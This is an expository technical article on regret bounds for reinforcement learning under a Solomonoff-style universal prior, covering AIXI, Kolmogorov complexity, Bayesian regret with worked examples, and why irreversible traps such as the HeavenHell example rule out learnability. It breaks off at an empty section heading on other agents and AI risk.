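# Regret bounds for reinforcement learning under a Solomonoff-style prior, and the problem of environment traps

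## What are the agent, the prior and the regret?

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that studies agents, usually computer programs, that learn by trial and error how to act in an unfamiliar environment. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and it tries to collect as much reward as it can. A regret bound is a theorem that limits how much reward the agent loses because it had to learn. Researchers have proved many such bounds for agents that consider a modest set of possible environments. Bounds are much harder to prove for an agent that starts out knowing almost nothing and gives some credence to every environment a computer program could generate. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to spread belief over all computable explanations of a stream of data, with more belief in the simpler ones, and from 2000 onwards Marcus Hutter built a theory of ideal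 agents on that proposal. Some of these environments contain traps, mistakes that no later action can undo, which are the main obstacle to a regret bound.

### The loop of actions and rewards

At each time step the agent takes an action, and the environment then produces an observation and a reward. The history is the list of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that chooses the next action, given the history. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of the next observation and reward, given the history and the latest action. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot. Its actions are motor movements and data packets, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal. The model assumes that the agent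 and the environment are separate and interact only through actions, observations and rewards. This assumption suits a chess program, but Leike concedes that it suits a robot less well, because the robot's computer is part of the world in which it acts.

Most work on reinforcement learning assumes a narrower kind of environment, a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. For example, the environment could be a lamp that is either green or red, and the agent can press a button or wait. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each step that ends on green and 0 for each step that ends on red. Waiting changes nothing, pressing on green turns the lamp red, and pressing on red turns it green with probability 1/10. This is an MDP with two states because the current colour and the action determine the probability of each next colour.

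Suppose one rule changes, so that a press on red works exactly when the number of presses so far, including the latest, is prime. The agent still sees only green or red, but the colour alone no longer predicts what a press will do, so the agent has to count. Adding a finite number of states to the model cannot fix this, because the primes never settle into a repeating pattern. As Leike notes, one can put any environment into state-based form by treating the whole history as the state. But then no state occurs twice, and the usual algorithms for MDPs rely on visiting each state many times. The universal prior covers such history-based environments, so the usual guarantees do not automatically carry over.

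To compare policies one needs a measure of total reward. The simplest fixes a horizon T and takes the expected sum up to that point:

V(π, μ, T) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T],

where π is the policy, μ is the environment and E stands for the average over all chance events. The alternative is to let rewards count for ever but for less and less, by multiplying the reward that lies k steps ahead by γᵏ for some discount γ between 0 and 1. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ), which therefore plays the part of T. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, multiply the discounted sum by 1−γ, so that it lies between 0 and 1 like the rewards themselves. With γ = 0.99 the first 100 steps carry about 63% of the total weight and the first 459 carry 99% of it. Events after that hardly matter to the agent, however long it lives.

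Leike adds some mild conditions, mainly that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the sets of actions, observations and rewards are finite. These conditions guarantee that every environment has an optimal policy. An agent that knows the environment μ can in principle calculate that policy. Hutter (2003) points out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that a finite lifetime leaves finitely many behaviours to compare. Finding a good policy is harder when the agent does not know μ.

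### A prior over every computable environment

An agent that does not know its environment can start from a prior, an assignment of weights to the candidates. The universal prior takes all computable environments as candidates and sets the weights by simplicity. Its measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity. Fix a universal machine U, that is, a computer that can run any program. The complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x and stop:

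K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }.

A very short program can print a string of a million zeros, but printing a record of a million coin flips almost always takes a program about as long as the record itself. For an environment μ, K(μ) is in effect the length of the shortest program that computes μ's probabilities. No finite MDP describes the lamp with the prime-number rule, but the lamp is simple in this sense because a test for primes takes only a few lines of code.

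The universal prior gives μ a weight of about 2^(−K(μ)). Each extra bit of program length halves the weight, so an environment that needs 110 bits gets about a thousandth of the weight of one that needs 100.

The weights of the infinitely many programs have a finite sum because, by definition, no program is the beginning of another. Without this rule, all 2ⁿ strings of n bits could be programs with weight 2⁻ⁿ, so each length would contribute 1 and the total would be infinite. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) proves that under the rule the sum is at most one, a result known as Kraft's inequality. The proof assigns to each program p the interval of numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary digits begin with p. A program of n bits gets an interval of length 2⁻ⁿ, which equals its weight. Two intervals can overlap only if one program begins with the other, so none of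 them overlap and their total length is at most 1. For example, the programs 0, 10, 110 and 111 have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and their intervals exactly fill the segment from 0 to 1. Each environment takes its weight from a single shortest program, so the weights of the environments also sum to at most one. If the sum is less than one, dividing each weight by it gives ordinary probabilities.

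No procedure can sort the programs that always produce an answer from those that sometimes run for ever, so Hutter's theory uses a slightly larger class of environments, those whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. The assumption that the true environment is in this class is fairly weak. Leike observes that current theories of quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable, and that nothing suggests that the universe is incomputable.

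The choice of U can affect how well the agent acts. Another universal machine U′ can run any program written for U by using an interpreter of some fixed length c. Complexity on U′ therefore exceeds complexity on U by at most c bits for any string, and the same holds in the other direction with another constant. A difference of c bits changes a string's weight by a factor of 2ᶜ, so a 100-bit interpreter allows a factor of about 10³⁰. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) notes that theorists often treat the choice of machine as irrelevant in the limit, but that it may well matter in practice. Treating it as irrelevant is reasonable for pure prediction, since enough data will outweigh any fixed factor. But when an agent acts, its prior also determines which data it collects. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats a warning from earlier work that an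 agent with a badly chosen universal prior may never come to act optimally.

### AIXI

AIXI is Hutter's name for the agent that maximises expected reward under the universal prior. In one formula, with the finite horizon from above, it is the policy

π(AIXI) = arg max_π Σ_ν 2^(−K(ν)) · V(π, ν, T),

where the sum runs over all environments ν in the class and "arg max" picks the policy with the highest total. Kim and Lee put the same thing more compactly: the weighted average of all the environments is itself an environment, the mixture, and AIXI is the optimal policy for the mixture. Learning needs no separate rule. As the history grows, an environment that gave high probability to what actually happened gains weight relative to the others, by Bayes' theorem, and the agent plans with the updated weights.

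The maximum in the formula is outside the sum over environments, so the agent must choose one policy for all of them. It is easy to get this order wrong when writing the formula out step by step, with maxima over actions alternating with averages over observations. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) puts the sum over environments to the left of the later maxima. Taken literally, that version describes an agent that learns the true environment right after its first action and would therefore do better than AIXI.

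AIXI is thus Bayes-optimal, meaning that no policy has a higher expected reward under the prior. Genewein and colleagues stress that this claim is limited, since in any particular environment some other policy may well collect more reward.

No computer can run AIXI. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, and Leike shows that even an unending computation that keeps revising its answer cannot, in general, converge to AIXI's actions, although it can converge to actions that are nearly as good. Hutter's time-limited variant, AIXItl, is computable, but its running time grows in proportion to t · 2^l, where t is the time limit and l is the maximum length of the programs it considers. At l = 100, 2^l exceeds 10³⁰. AIXI serves here as an idealised agent with no limits on computing power. This makes negative results about it stronger, because if no policy can satisfy a regret bound, no computable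 policy can.

### Regret in a single environment

The regret of a policy π in an environment μ is the expected reward of the best policy for μ minus that of π:

Reg(π, μ, T) = max_π′ V(π′, μ, T) − V(π, μ, T).

The best policy in this comparison is one chosen with knowledge of μ and followed from the first step. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than T, so that the average regret per step tends to zero. The agent may still keep losing reward forever relative to the best policy.

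A bandit is an MDP with a single state, like a row of slot machines with fixed odds. Suppose a bandit has two arms, where arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, arm B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.4, and both otherwise give nothing. The best policy always pulls A, for an expected total reward of 0.6T over T steps. An agent that picks an arm at random on every step has an expected total of 0.5T, so its regret is 0.1T. That is 100 over a thousand steps and 100,000 over a million, and the loss per step stays at 0.1.

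Now let the agent try each arm n times and then stay with the one that paid more often. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far averages stray from their expected values, puts the probability of ending up with the wrong arm at no more than e^(−0.02n). With n = 50 ln T this probability is at most 1/T. The trials of arm B cost 0.2 each, or 10 ln T altogether. A wrong final choice would cost at most 0.2T, which after multiplication by its probability adds no more than 0.2. The regret is therefore at most about 10 ln T + 0.2:

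| Horizon T | Regret, random choice | Regret, trials first (at most about) | Loss per step, trials first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 69 | 0.07 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 138 | 0.00014 |

The second agent's regret is sublinear. It needs to know T and the gap between the arms to choose n, but sublinear regret does not require that knowledge. Leike mentions an agent that usually pulls the arm with the better record but, at step t, picks an arm at random with probability 1/t. This agent also comes close to optimal in the long run.

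A policy can have low regret in one environment by luck, without learning anything. In this bandit, the policy "always pull A" has zero regret. Swapping the two arms raises its regret to 0.2T, while the agent that tries both arms does as well as before. A claim about learning therefore has to cover many environments. Bayesian regret does this by averaging regret over the hypotheses in the prior. Researchers call a class of environments or a prior learnable if some family of policies, with possibly a different policy for each horizon, has regret per step that approaches zero as the horizon grows.

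### Traps, communicating MDPs and diameter

In a bandit every mistake is over as soon as the agent has made it. The lamp is less forgiving. A press on green turns it red, and the agent then needs ten presses on average to get back, so that one mistaken press costs ten units of reward. Still, the agent can always return. An MDP in which every state can be reached from every other is communicating, and its diameter τ is the largest expected travel time between two states under the fastest policy. The lamp has diameter 10, since the way from green to red takes a single press. (Leike's term for this property is "weakly communicating". He reserves "ergodic" for the stronger condition that every policy eventually gets from any state to any other, which the lamp fails, because an agent that always waits never leaves green.)

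Suppose now that a press on red never works. Red is then a trap, meaning a state after which the agent loses a fixed share of the long-run reward whatever it does. The action that leads there, here the first press on green, is also called a trap. There is a continuous range of cases between this lamp and the previous one. If a press on red works one time in a million, the MDP is communicating, with a diameter of a million, but an agent with a horizon of a thousand steps would hardly notice the difference between this and a true trap.

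For this reason regret bounds for MDPs usually contain the diameter τ. Leike cites a 2009 bound by Peter Auer and colleagues, which limits the regret to τ · S · √(A · T), up to constants and logarithmic factors, for an MDP with S states and A actions. The bound is sublinear in T, but the horizon T has to grow with the square of τ for the bound to be useful. An MDP with a trap has no finite diameter. The universal prior gives positive weight to both the forgiving and the unforgiving lamp, and their programs differ by only a few bits.

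What does regret mean when we average it over a prior that contains every computable environment? How do traps affect that average? How good a bound can we get if we exclude traps?

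## What does Bayesian regret mean when the prior is universal?

Bayesian regret is the average of the regrets in all candidate environments, weighted by the prior. Each environment with positive weight in the prior counts as one hypothesis. If w(ν) stands for the weight of hypothesis ν, the Bayesian regret of a policy π up to the horizon T is

BReg(π, T) = Σ_ν w(ν) · [max_π′ V(π′, ν, T) − V(π, ν, T)].

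Under the universal prior the sum runs over every environment in Hutter's class, and w(ν) is about 2^(−K(ν)).

Suppose a hypothesis ν is drawn at random from the prior. The bracket is the regret in ν, which is the best policy's expected total reward minus the agent's, and the sum averages this regret over all possible draws. Because the maximum is inside the sum, the best policy can differ between hypotheses, while the agent must use the same π for all of them. The agent is therefore compared with a rival who knows ν before the first action.

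*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses the simplest kind of prior, which gives each of N hypotheses a weight of 1/N, so Bayesian regret is the plain average of the N regrets. The paper multiplies discounted rewards by 1−γ, so its regret corresponds to the regret per step, BReg/T, in the notation used here.

### An example with three hypotheses

Suppose that an agent has three buttons and presses one of them at each step. Button A always pays 0.5. The agent does not know what the other two pay, and its prior contains three hypotheses:

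- Hypothesis A, with weight 1/2: B and C never pay anything, so A is the best button.
- Hypothesis B, with weight 1/4: B always pays 1 and C never pays.
- Hypothesis C, with weight 1/4: C always pays 1 and B never pays.

These are the weights 2^(−K) for programs of one, two and two bits. Each hypothesis is deterministic, so pressing a button once reveals its reward.

Over a horizon of 100 steps, the best policies for the three hypotheses earn 50, 100 and 100, and the weighted average is 1/2 · 50 + 1/4 · 100 + 1/4 · 100 = 75. The table compares this benchmark with three policies that an agent could follow without knowing which hypothesis is true.

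| Policy | Reward under A | Reward under B | Reward under C | Expected reward | Bayesian regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark: best policy for each hypothesis | 50 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 0 |
| Always press A | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Try B once; if it pays nothing, press A | 49.5 | 100 | 49.5 | 62.125 | 12.875 |
| Try B, then C; if neither pays, press A | 49 | 100 | 99 | 74.25 | 0.75 |

Under hypothesis A, the last policy wastes two presses and then earns 98 · 0.5 = 49. It wastes no presses under B and one under C. Its regrets under A, B and C are 1, 0 and 1, so its Bayesian regret is 1/2 · 1 + 1/4 · 0 + 1/4 · 1 = 0.75.

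No policy does better at this horizon. If pressing B gives no reward, Bayes' theorem raises the weight of hypothesis A to 2/3 and that of hypothesis C to 1/3. With 99 steps left, trying C has an expected reward of 2/3 · 49 + 1/3 · 99, or about 65.7, against 49.5 for going straight to A. Delaying the trials would only leave fewer steps to benefit from a discovery. With a horizon of two steps, however, always pressing A is better because its Bayesian regret is 0.5, while that of trying both buttons is still 0.75.

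### Least regret and most reward

In every row of the table the expected reward and the Bayesian regret add up to 75. This holds in general, because the sum in the definition splits into two parts:

BReg(π, T) = Σ_ν w(ν) · max_π′ V(π′, ν, T) − Σ_ν w(ν) · V(π, ν, T).

The first part does not depend on the agent's policy π, so it is a fixed number for a given prior and horizon, like the 75 in the example. The second part is the expected reward of π under the prior. The policy with the least Bayesian regret is therefore the one with the highest expected reward, which under the universal prior is AIXI.

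The expected reward under the prior also equals the expected reward in a single environment, the mixture. Hutter derives this in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* from how the mixture assigns probabilities. For any policy, the probability of a history in the mixture is the weighted average of its probabilities under the hypotheses, as *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) also notes. The total reward depends only on the history, so its expected value in the mixture is the average of its expected values under the hypotheses, with the same weights.

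The averaging applies to whole histories, and repeating it at each step with the original weights gives the wrong distribution. Suppose a coin either always lands heads or always lands tails, and the two hypotheses are equally likely. In the mixture, two tosses give two heads or two tails, each with probability 1/2. Averaging afresh at every toss would produce a fair coin, which gives one head and one tail half of the time. An agent facing that fair coin could learn nothing from the first toss, even though the first toss in the mixture determines all the others.

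Minimising Bayesian regret is the same as maximising expected reward, but the regret also measures how much the agent lost through ignorance. An expected reward of 74.25 could be excellent or poor, but the Bayesian regret of 0.75 shows that an agent that knew the environment could have gained only 0.75 more on average.

The least possible Bayesian regret is therefore the most reward an agent should give up to learn the true hypothesis before it starts. Decision theorists call this the expected value of perfect information. It is never negative because, as Hutter proves, the best value in the mixture is at most the weighted average of the best values under the separate hypotheses. AIXI attains the least Bayesian regret under the universal prior, but that minimum may still be large.

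### One prior, several regrets

The benchmark depends on what counts as a single hypothesis. Suppose we merge hypotheses B and C into one with weight 1/2, in which a fair coin permanently decides at the start which of the two buttons pays. The agent faces the same probabilities as before. But the best policy for the merged hypothesis, like the agent, has to try the buttons to find the one that pays, so it earns 1/2 · 100 + 1/2 · 99 = 99.5 instead of 100. The benchmark falls to 1/2 · 50 + 1/2 · 99.5 = 74.75.

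One can also merge the three hypotheses into a single hypothesis whose environment is their mixture. The benchmark is then the best policy for the mixture. This is the Bayes-optimal policy, which therefore has zero regret.

| Hypotheses | Benchmark | Regret of trying B, then C | Regret of always pressing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 75 | 0.75 | 25 |
| A, and "B or C by coin toss" | 74.75 | 0.5 | 24.75 |
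| Everything merged | 74.25 | 0 | 24.25 |

The expected rewards of the two policies are 74.25 and 50 in every row, so their regrets always differ by 24.25. Merging hypotheses can lower the benchmark but cannot raise it, because one policy for the whole group cannot earn more on average than a separate best policy for each member. This follows from applying Hutter's inequality to the merged group.

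Splitting a hypothesis has the opposite effect and can turn zero regret into linear regret. Suppose an agent guesses the toss of a fair coin at each of T steps and earns a reward of 1 for each correct guess. If "fair coin" is a single hypothesis, every policy has an expected reward of T/2 and therefore zero regret. If each of the 2^T possible sequences of tosses is instead a separate hypothesis with equal weight, the best policy for a known sequence earns T. Every agent still has an expected reward of T/2, so its Bayesian regret is now T/2.

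The split thus separates ignorance of which hypothesis is true from chance, the randomness that remains within a hypothesis. The benchmark policy has no such ignorance, but chance affects it as much as it affects the agent. Under the universal prior, the usual choice is to treat each computable environment as one hypothesis. A fair coin has a very short program, so its tosses count as chance. But if a program contains a fixed list of coin-like bits, each possible list is a separate hypothesis, and the benchmark policy uses the bits from the start. The mathematics doesn't require treating each environment as its own hypothesis, and one proposal for better bounds instead groups environments by the structured part of their programs.

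AIXI's behaviour does not depend on how the prior is split into hypotheses, because its formula involves only expected reward. A claim that AIXI has low or high Bayesian regret is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the hypotheses. From here on, each environment is one hypothesis.

### From the average to a single environment

*Embedded Agency* (2019) observes that AIXI gets the maximum expected reward if the environment really is drawn from the Solomonoff distribution. But few people would claim that the world came about this way. We usually want a guarantee for the one environment μ that the agent is in, and for that it is enough that the prior gives μ positive weight. *Embedded Agency* calls this weaker assumption realizability.

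A bound on the average does give a bound for each environment, because regrets are never negative. No policy can beat the best policy for μ in μ itself. The term for μ in the sum is therefore at most the whole sum:

w(μ) · Reg(π, μ, T) ≤ BReg(π, T).

Dividing by the weight gives

Reg(π, μ, T) ≤ BReg(π, T) / w(μ) ≈ 2^K(μ) · BReg(π, T).

In the three-button example, trying B and then C has a Bayesian regret of 0.75. Dividing by the prior weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 shows that its regret is at most 1.5 under hypothesis A and at most 3 under hypotheses B and C. Its actual regret is 1 under A, 0 under B and 1 under C. Kosoy gives N hypotheses equal weight, so each bound is N times the Bayesian regret. She remarks that her bound on the average implies a worst-case bound that is larger by another factor of N.

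Under the universal prior, the factor doubles with every bit of complexity. It is 1,024 for K = 10 and 1,073,741,824 for K = 30. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent had a Bayesian regret of at most √T. Its regret in μ would then be at most 2^K · √T. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret can never exceed T, so this bound is useful only once T exceeds 2^(2K).

| K(μ) | Factor 2^K | Horizon at which the bound drops below T | Horizon at which the bound drops to 1% of T |
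|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 10³ | about 10⁶ | about 10¹⁰ |
| 30 | about 10⁹ | about 10¹⁸ | about 10²² |

At one step per second, a million steps take about 12 days. For K = 30, the bound drops below T only after about 37 billion years, well over twice the age of the universe. Thirty bits is less than four characters of ordinary text, far too little to describe a realistic environment.

One might hope that this factor is only a weakness of the proof. It is not, as a variant of the button example shows. Leave out hypothesis B, give hypothesis C a weight of 2^(−30), and give all the remaining weight to hypothesis A. Pressing C once costs 0.5 under hypothesis A. Under hypothesis C it reveals the better button and so raises the total reward from T/2 to T. The trial is worthwhile only if

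2^(−30) · T/2 > (1 − 2^(−30)) · 1/2,

that is, if T is greater than 2^30 − 1. With a horizon of a billion steps, the Bayes-optimal agent never presses C. If hypothesis C is true, the agent loses half a billion units, half of what it could have had. Its Bayesian regret is only about 0.47, and dividing this by the weight 2^(−30) gives exactly half a billion. No general argument can therefore improve on the division by the weight, even for Bayes-optimal agents and even where the agent can undo every mistake with its next press.

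The agent's neglect of C is reasonable by the standard of its prior. Hutter shows that if another policy earns less than the Bayes-optimal one in a single environment λ, it can gain at most w(λ)/w(μ) units in another environment μ for each unit it loses in λ. Under the universal prior, this ratio is about 2^(K(μ)−K(λ)). A Bayes-optimal agent may therefore forgo an enormous gain in a complex environment to avoid a small loss in a simple one.

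The bound also depends on the choice of universal machine. A change of machine that adds 20 bits to K(μ) makes the bound for μ about a million times weaker.

### Learnability

With such large factors, one may first ask only for learnability, a loss per step that tends to zero. In symbols, there has to be a family of policies π_1, π_2, π_3, …, one for each horizon, such that for every environment ν in the class

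Reg(π_T, ν, T) / T → 0 as T → ∞.

The family has to be chosen before ν and work for every ν. If one could choose it after seeing ν, every class would be learnable, because the best policy for ν has no regret in ν.

Hutter calls policies with this property self-optimizing. The policy may change with the horizon because a longer life justifies more exploration, as in the button example, where trying both buttons is worthwhile at T = 100 but not at T = 2. Hutter considers it a weakness that the result applies to a sequence of policies rather than a single agent that lives forever. He removes this weakness by discounting rewards so that the agent looks further ahead as it ages. Kosoy's algorithm has a similar limitation because its parameters depend on the discount.

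A second natural definition of learnability for a prior is that BReg(π_T, T)/T tends to zero for some family of policies. The two definitions agree if the prior is countable, meaning that its hypotheses can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The universal prior is countable because there are only countably many programs.

If the Bayesian regret per step tends to zero, so does the regret per step in each environment ν, because the regret in ν is at most the Bayesian regret divided by the fixed weight w(ν).

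The other direction needs an argument, because an average of infinitely many regrets need not tend to zero even if each regret does. Suppose the family π_T has regret per step that tends to zero in every hypothesis, and let ε be any positive number. The weights sum to at most one, so we can choose finitely many hypotheses such that the rest have total weight at most ε/2. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the regret per step in any hypothesis is at most 1, and the remaining hypotheses contribute at most ε/2 to the average at every horizon. In each chosen hypothesis, the regret per step stays below ε/2 beyond some horizon. Beyond the largest of these horizons, the chosen hypotheses also contribute at most ε/2, so the Bayesian regret per step is at most ε. Since ε was arbitrary, the Bayesian regret per step tends to zero.

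The proof fails if rewards are unbounded. For example, hypothesis n could have weight 2^(−n) and a loss of 2ⁿ per step at every horizon below n. At any horizon m, each hypothesis with n > m then contributes 2^(−n) × 2ⁿ = 1 to the average loss. There are infinitely many such hypotheses, so the average is infinite, even though the loss under each one eventually stops.

Even with bounded rewards, the argument gives no rate of convergence, because it shows that a largest horizon exists but does not bound its size. Suppose that under hypothesis n, again with a weight of 2^(−n), the agent loses its whole reward at every horizon up to t_n and nothing at longer ones. To bring the average loss per step below 1%, the horizon has to exceed t_7, because the hypotheses after the seventh together weigh 1/128. The theorem covers both t_n = 2ⁿ, where a horizon just over 128 is enough, and t_n = 2^(2ⁿ), where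 the horizon has to exceed 2^128, or about 3 · 10³⁸.

A rate carries over to the Bayes-optimal policy only if the same bound holds in every hypothesis. If some family of policies loses at most f(T) in every environment, its Bayesian regret is also at most f(T), and the Bayes-optimal policy loses at most f(T)/w(μ) in μ. Hutter's example is the class of MDPs in which some policy keeps returning to every state. For each such MDP ν, he obtains a loss per step of at most c_ν · T^(−1/3), where c_ν depends on ν. A finite class has a largest constant, so the rate carries over. An infinite class may have no largest constant, and in that case he claims only convergence.

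Because of the equivalence, we need to examine only the Bayes-optimal policies. If any family of policies learns the class, its Bayesian regret per step tends to zero. The Bayes-optimal policies have at most the same Bayesian regret, so they learn the class too. This is Hutter's main theorem, and the *proof section to an introduction to reinforcement learning* states it for any countable class and any prior that gives positive weight to every member. Therefore, if the Bayes-optimal policies do not learn the class, no other policies do.

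It also follows that learnability depends only on which environments the class contains. Switching to another universal machine, or replacing 2^(−K) with any other positive weights, does not change whether the class is learnable. If the class of all computable environments is not learnable, the remaining options are to remove environments from it, give the agent outside help, or ask for something other than vanishing regret.

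## Why does one irreversible choice rule out a regret bound?

The class of all computable environments is not learnable, and two simple members are enough to prove this. In both, the first action determines every later reward. In environment ν_A, starting with action A gives a reward of 1 at every step, and starting with B gives a reward of 0 at every step. In environment ν_B, the two actions swap roles. Before its first action, the agent observes nothing that distinguishes the two environments.

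Hutter calls this pair of environments the HeavenHell example in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, where he looks for a self-optimizing policy, one whose loss per step tends to zero in every environment. An agent that knows which environment it is in goes to heaven and collects the full reward. If an agent without that knowledge always starts with the same action, it collects nothing in one of the two environments. So no single policy, including AIXI's, can do well in both.

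In Kosoy's version, the first environment has two states. The agent receives a reward of 1 as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes b, it moves to the second state and receives 0 forever, whatever it does. The second environment swaps a and b. She concludes that every algorithm has linear regret in at least one of the two environments, so even a class of two environments can be unlearnable.

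*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls the same example the "Heaven or Hell" problem and uses it to explain why an agent has no hope of success without further assumptions. An unexplored action could lead to paradise or disaster, so the agent can neither neglect it nor risk trying it. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) recall that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He wisely didn't try, but he was bothered that he might be missing something enormous.

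### The lower bound

A policy may choose at random, so let q be the probability that it starts with A. Its regret is then (1−q)T in ν_A and qT in ν_B. These add up to T for every q, so at least one of them is T/2 or more, and a fair coin makes both exactly T/2.

Now let w_A and w_B be the weights of the two environments in the prior. Together they contribute

w_A · (1−q) · T + w_B · q · T ≥ min(w_A, w_B) · T

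to the Bayesian regret, because an average of two numbers cannot be less than the smaller one. Every other environment contributes zero or more. Therefore

BReg(π, T) / T ≥ min(w_A, w_B)

for every policy π and every horizon T. With discounted rewards, multiplied by 1−γ as before, the same bound holds for every γ.

The universal prior includes both environments, because a program for either one only has to compare the first action with a stored letter and then repeat the same reward. Suppose their weights are w_A = 2^(−10) and w_B = 2^(−12).

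| First action | Regret per step in ν_A | Regret per step in ν_B | Contribution to Bayesian regret per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 1 | 1/4096 ≈ 0.00024 |
| A or B by coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | ≈ 0.00061 |
| Always B | 1 | 0 | 1/1024 ≈ 0.00098 |

For this pair, the best policy starts with A, and even that adds 1/4096 per step to the Bayesian regret. The regret is therefore at least 244 over a million steps and at least 244,000 over a billion. The √T bound used as an illustration earlier cannot hold under this prior, because it fails for every T above 2^24, or about 17 million steps.

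The small loss of 1/4096 per step is an average over ν_A, where the agent loses nothing, and ν_B, where it loses everything. Both weights are positive on every universal machine, so the Bayesian regret per step under a universal prior does not tend to zero.

The three-button example shows the effect of irreversibility alone. Trying B and then C had a Bayesian regret of 0.75, which doesn't grow with the horizon. If the first press were binding forever, with the same prior and rewards, the best choice would be button A, which earns T/2, while the benchmark earns 3T/4. The least possible Bayesian regret would then be T/4, or 250,000 over a million steps.

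When an agent only predicts a sequence, its guesses do not affect what comes next, and Hutter can bound its errors using the Kolmogorov complexity K(μ) of the true source μ. For an agent that acts, he finds no useful bound that depends on K(μ) alone. Both environments in the pair have very short programs, so even a bound as loose as 2^K(μ) · √T fails in one of them once T is large enough.

### Data, horizon and algorithm

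The agent has to choose before it has any data, so more data would not help. One step later it knows exactly which environment it is in, but by then all actions have the same effect.

The lower bound still holds if the agent can postpone the choice but learns nothing while it waits. Suppose a third action, waiting, gives a reward of 0.5 per step and leaves the choice open. An agent that waits for n steps and then plays A receives a total reward of n/2 + (T − n) in ν_A and n/2 in ν_B. These totals add up to T for every n, so the two regrets still add up to T.

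Gathering a lot of data first does not make the agent safe either. For any n, the class contains two environments that behave identically up to step n and then offer the choice between heaven and hell. A program for such an environment has to store n, which takes little more than 20 bits for n = 1,000,000. After a million harmless steps, the agent still has no evidence about which of the two environments it is in, and if it chooses wrongly, it loses the reward from the remaining T − n steps.

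Leike points out that a longer horizon makes it easier to recover from repairable mistakes, because the optimal policy has more time to do so. If the red lamp turns green on one press in a million, an agent that lives for a trillion steps loses only a small fraction of the possible reward by turning it red once. Hell has no way out, so both the possible reward and the loss grow in proportion to T.

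A cleverer algorithm can't avoid this problem, because the proof depends only on the probability q and not on how the agent arrived at it. An agent with unlimited computing power, or one that uses a different policy for each horizon, still has some q between 0 and 1.

The difficulty also arises without a universal prior. Tewari (2012) says in *REGAL* that regret guarantees for general MDPs are clearly impossible without changing the criterion, since the agent might be in a state from which it cannot reach the best rewards.

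### Why optimism and forced exploration fail

Many algorithms with good regret bounds follow a principle called optimism in the face of uncertainty, which means treating an option they know little about as if it were as good as it could be. The agent tries the option and either collects the reward it hoped for or soon learns that the option is worse and stops choosing it. When there are finitely many options and each wrong guess loses a limited amount of reward, the total reward lost while learning is limited too.

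This reasoning breaks down when a disappointment lasts for ever. Suppose that action A always pays 0.9, while the first use of action B commits the agent to either 1 for ever or 0 for ever. An optimistic agent tries B because 1 is more than 0.9, no matter how unlikely the good outcome is. If its probability is 1/1000, trying B changes the expected reward per step by

0.001 · 0.1 − 0.999 · 0.9 ≈ −0.9,

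which is nearly all the agent had. A Bayes-optimal agent with a long horizon tries B only if the good outcome has a probability above 0.9. If the agent could go back to A, a failed trial would cost it 0.9 just once.

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) reports this failure in simulations. The simulations used an adapted version of R-MAX, an algorithm that adds a bonus equal to the highest possible reward to any transition it does not yet know well. In the grid worlds, the agent could go down any cliff but climb only one level at a time. The agent using R-MAX went down into places it couldn't leave, in one case before it had seen the whole map.

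They also simulated a rover on a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. It could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. The unconstrained explorer promptly got stuck in a crater. Over 15,000 steps it reduced the entropy of its height map, a measure of the remaining uncertainty, by 3,214. An explorer that had to keep a 70% chance of being able to return to its starting point reduced it by 35,975. On this one terrain, the unconstrained explorer did worse even at exploration.

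Other algorithms force themselves to explore by acting at random now and then. Consider again the agent that picks an action at random with probability 1/t at step t, which does well in a bandit. Put it in Kosoy's first environment and suppose that, apart from the random picks, it always takes the correct action a. Half of the random picks fall on b, so the risk at step t is 1/(2t). The probability of surviving T steps is

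(1 − 1/2) · (1 − 1/4) · (1 − 1/6) · … · (1 − 1/(2T)) ≈ 1/√(πT).

This is about 5.6% after 100 steps and 0.06% after a million. Over a million steps, the agent earns an average of about 0.001 per step, when it could have earned 1.

If the agent explores less, with probability 1/t² at step t, it has a 36% chance of never entering the trap. But it then makes only about 1.6 random picks in expectation over its entire life, so in an ordinary bandit it can easily settle on the worse arm for good. An agent that makes infinitely many random picks in expectation is certain to enter a trap that stays within reach, while one that makes finitely many may fail to learn even where no trap exists.

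Kosoy states that algorithms designed for sublinear regret in sufficiently general classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter. Cohen and colleagues call it well known that agents designed for sublinear regret in trap-free MDPs fall into traps if there are any. The designers had no reason to prevent this, because a bad action does no lasting harm in the settings they studied. In some of those settings, the environment returns to its initial state after each episode, so a trap affects at most the rest of one episode.

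AIXI instead compares the possible gain from an action with the possible loss. Cohen and colleagues note that it may at some point stop exploring because the risk is no longer worthwhile, and they find this reasonable. But caution does not produce a regret bound either, because the cautious agent loses reward at every step in environments where the untried action leads to heaven.

### Other agents, planning and AI risk

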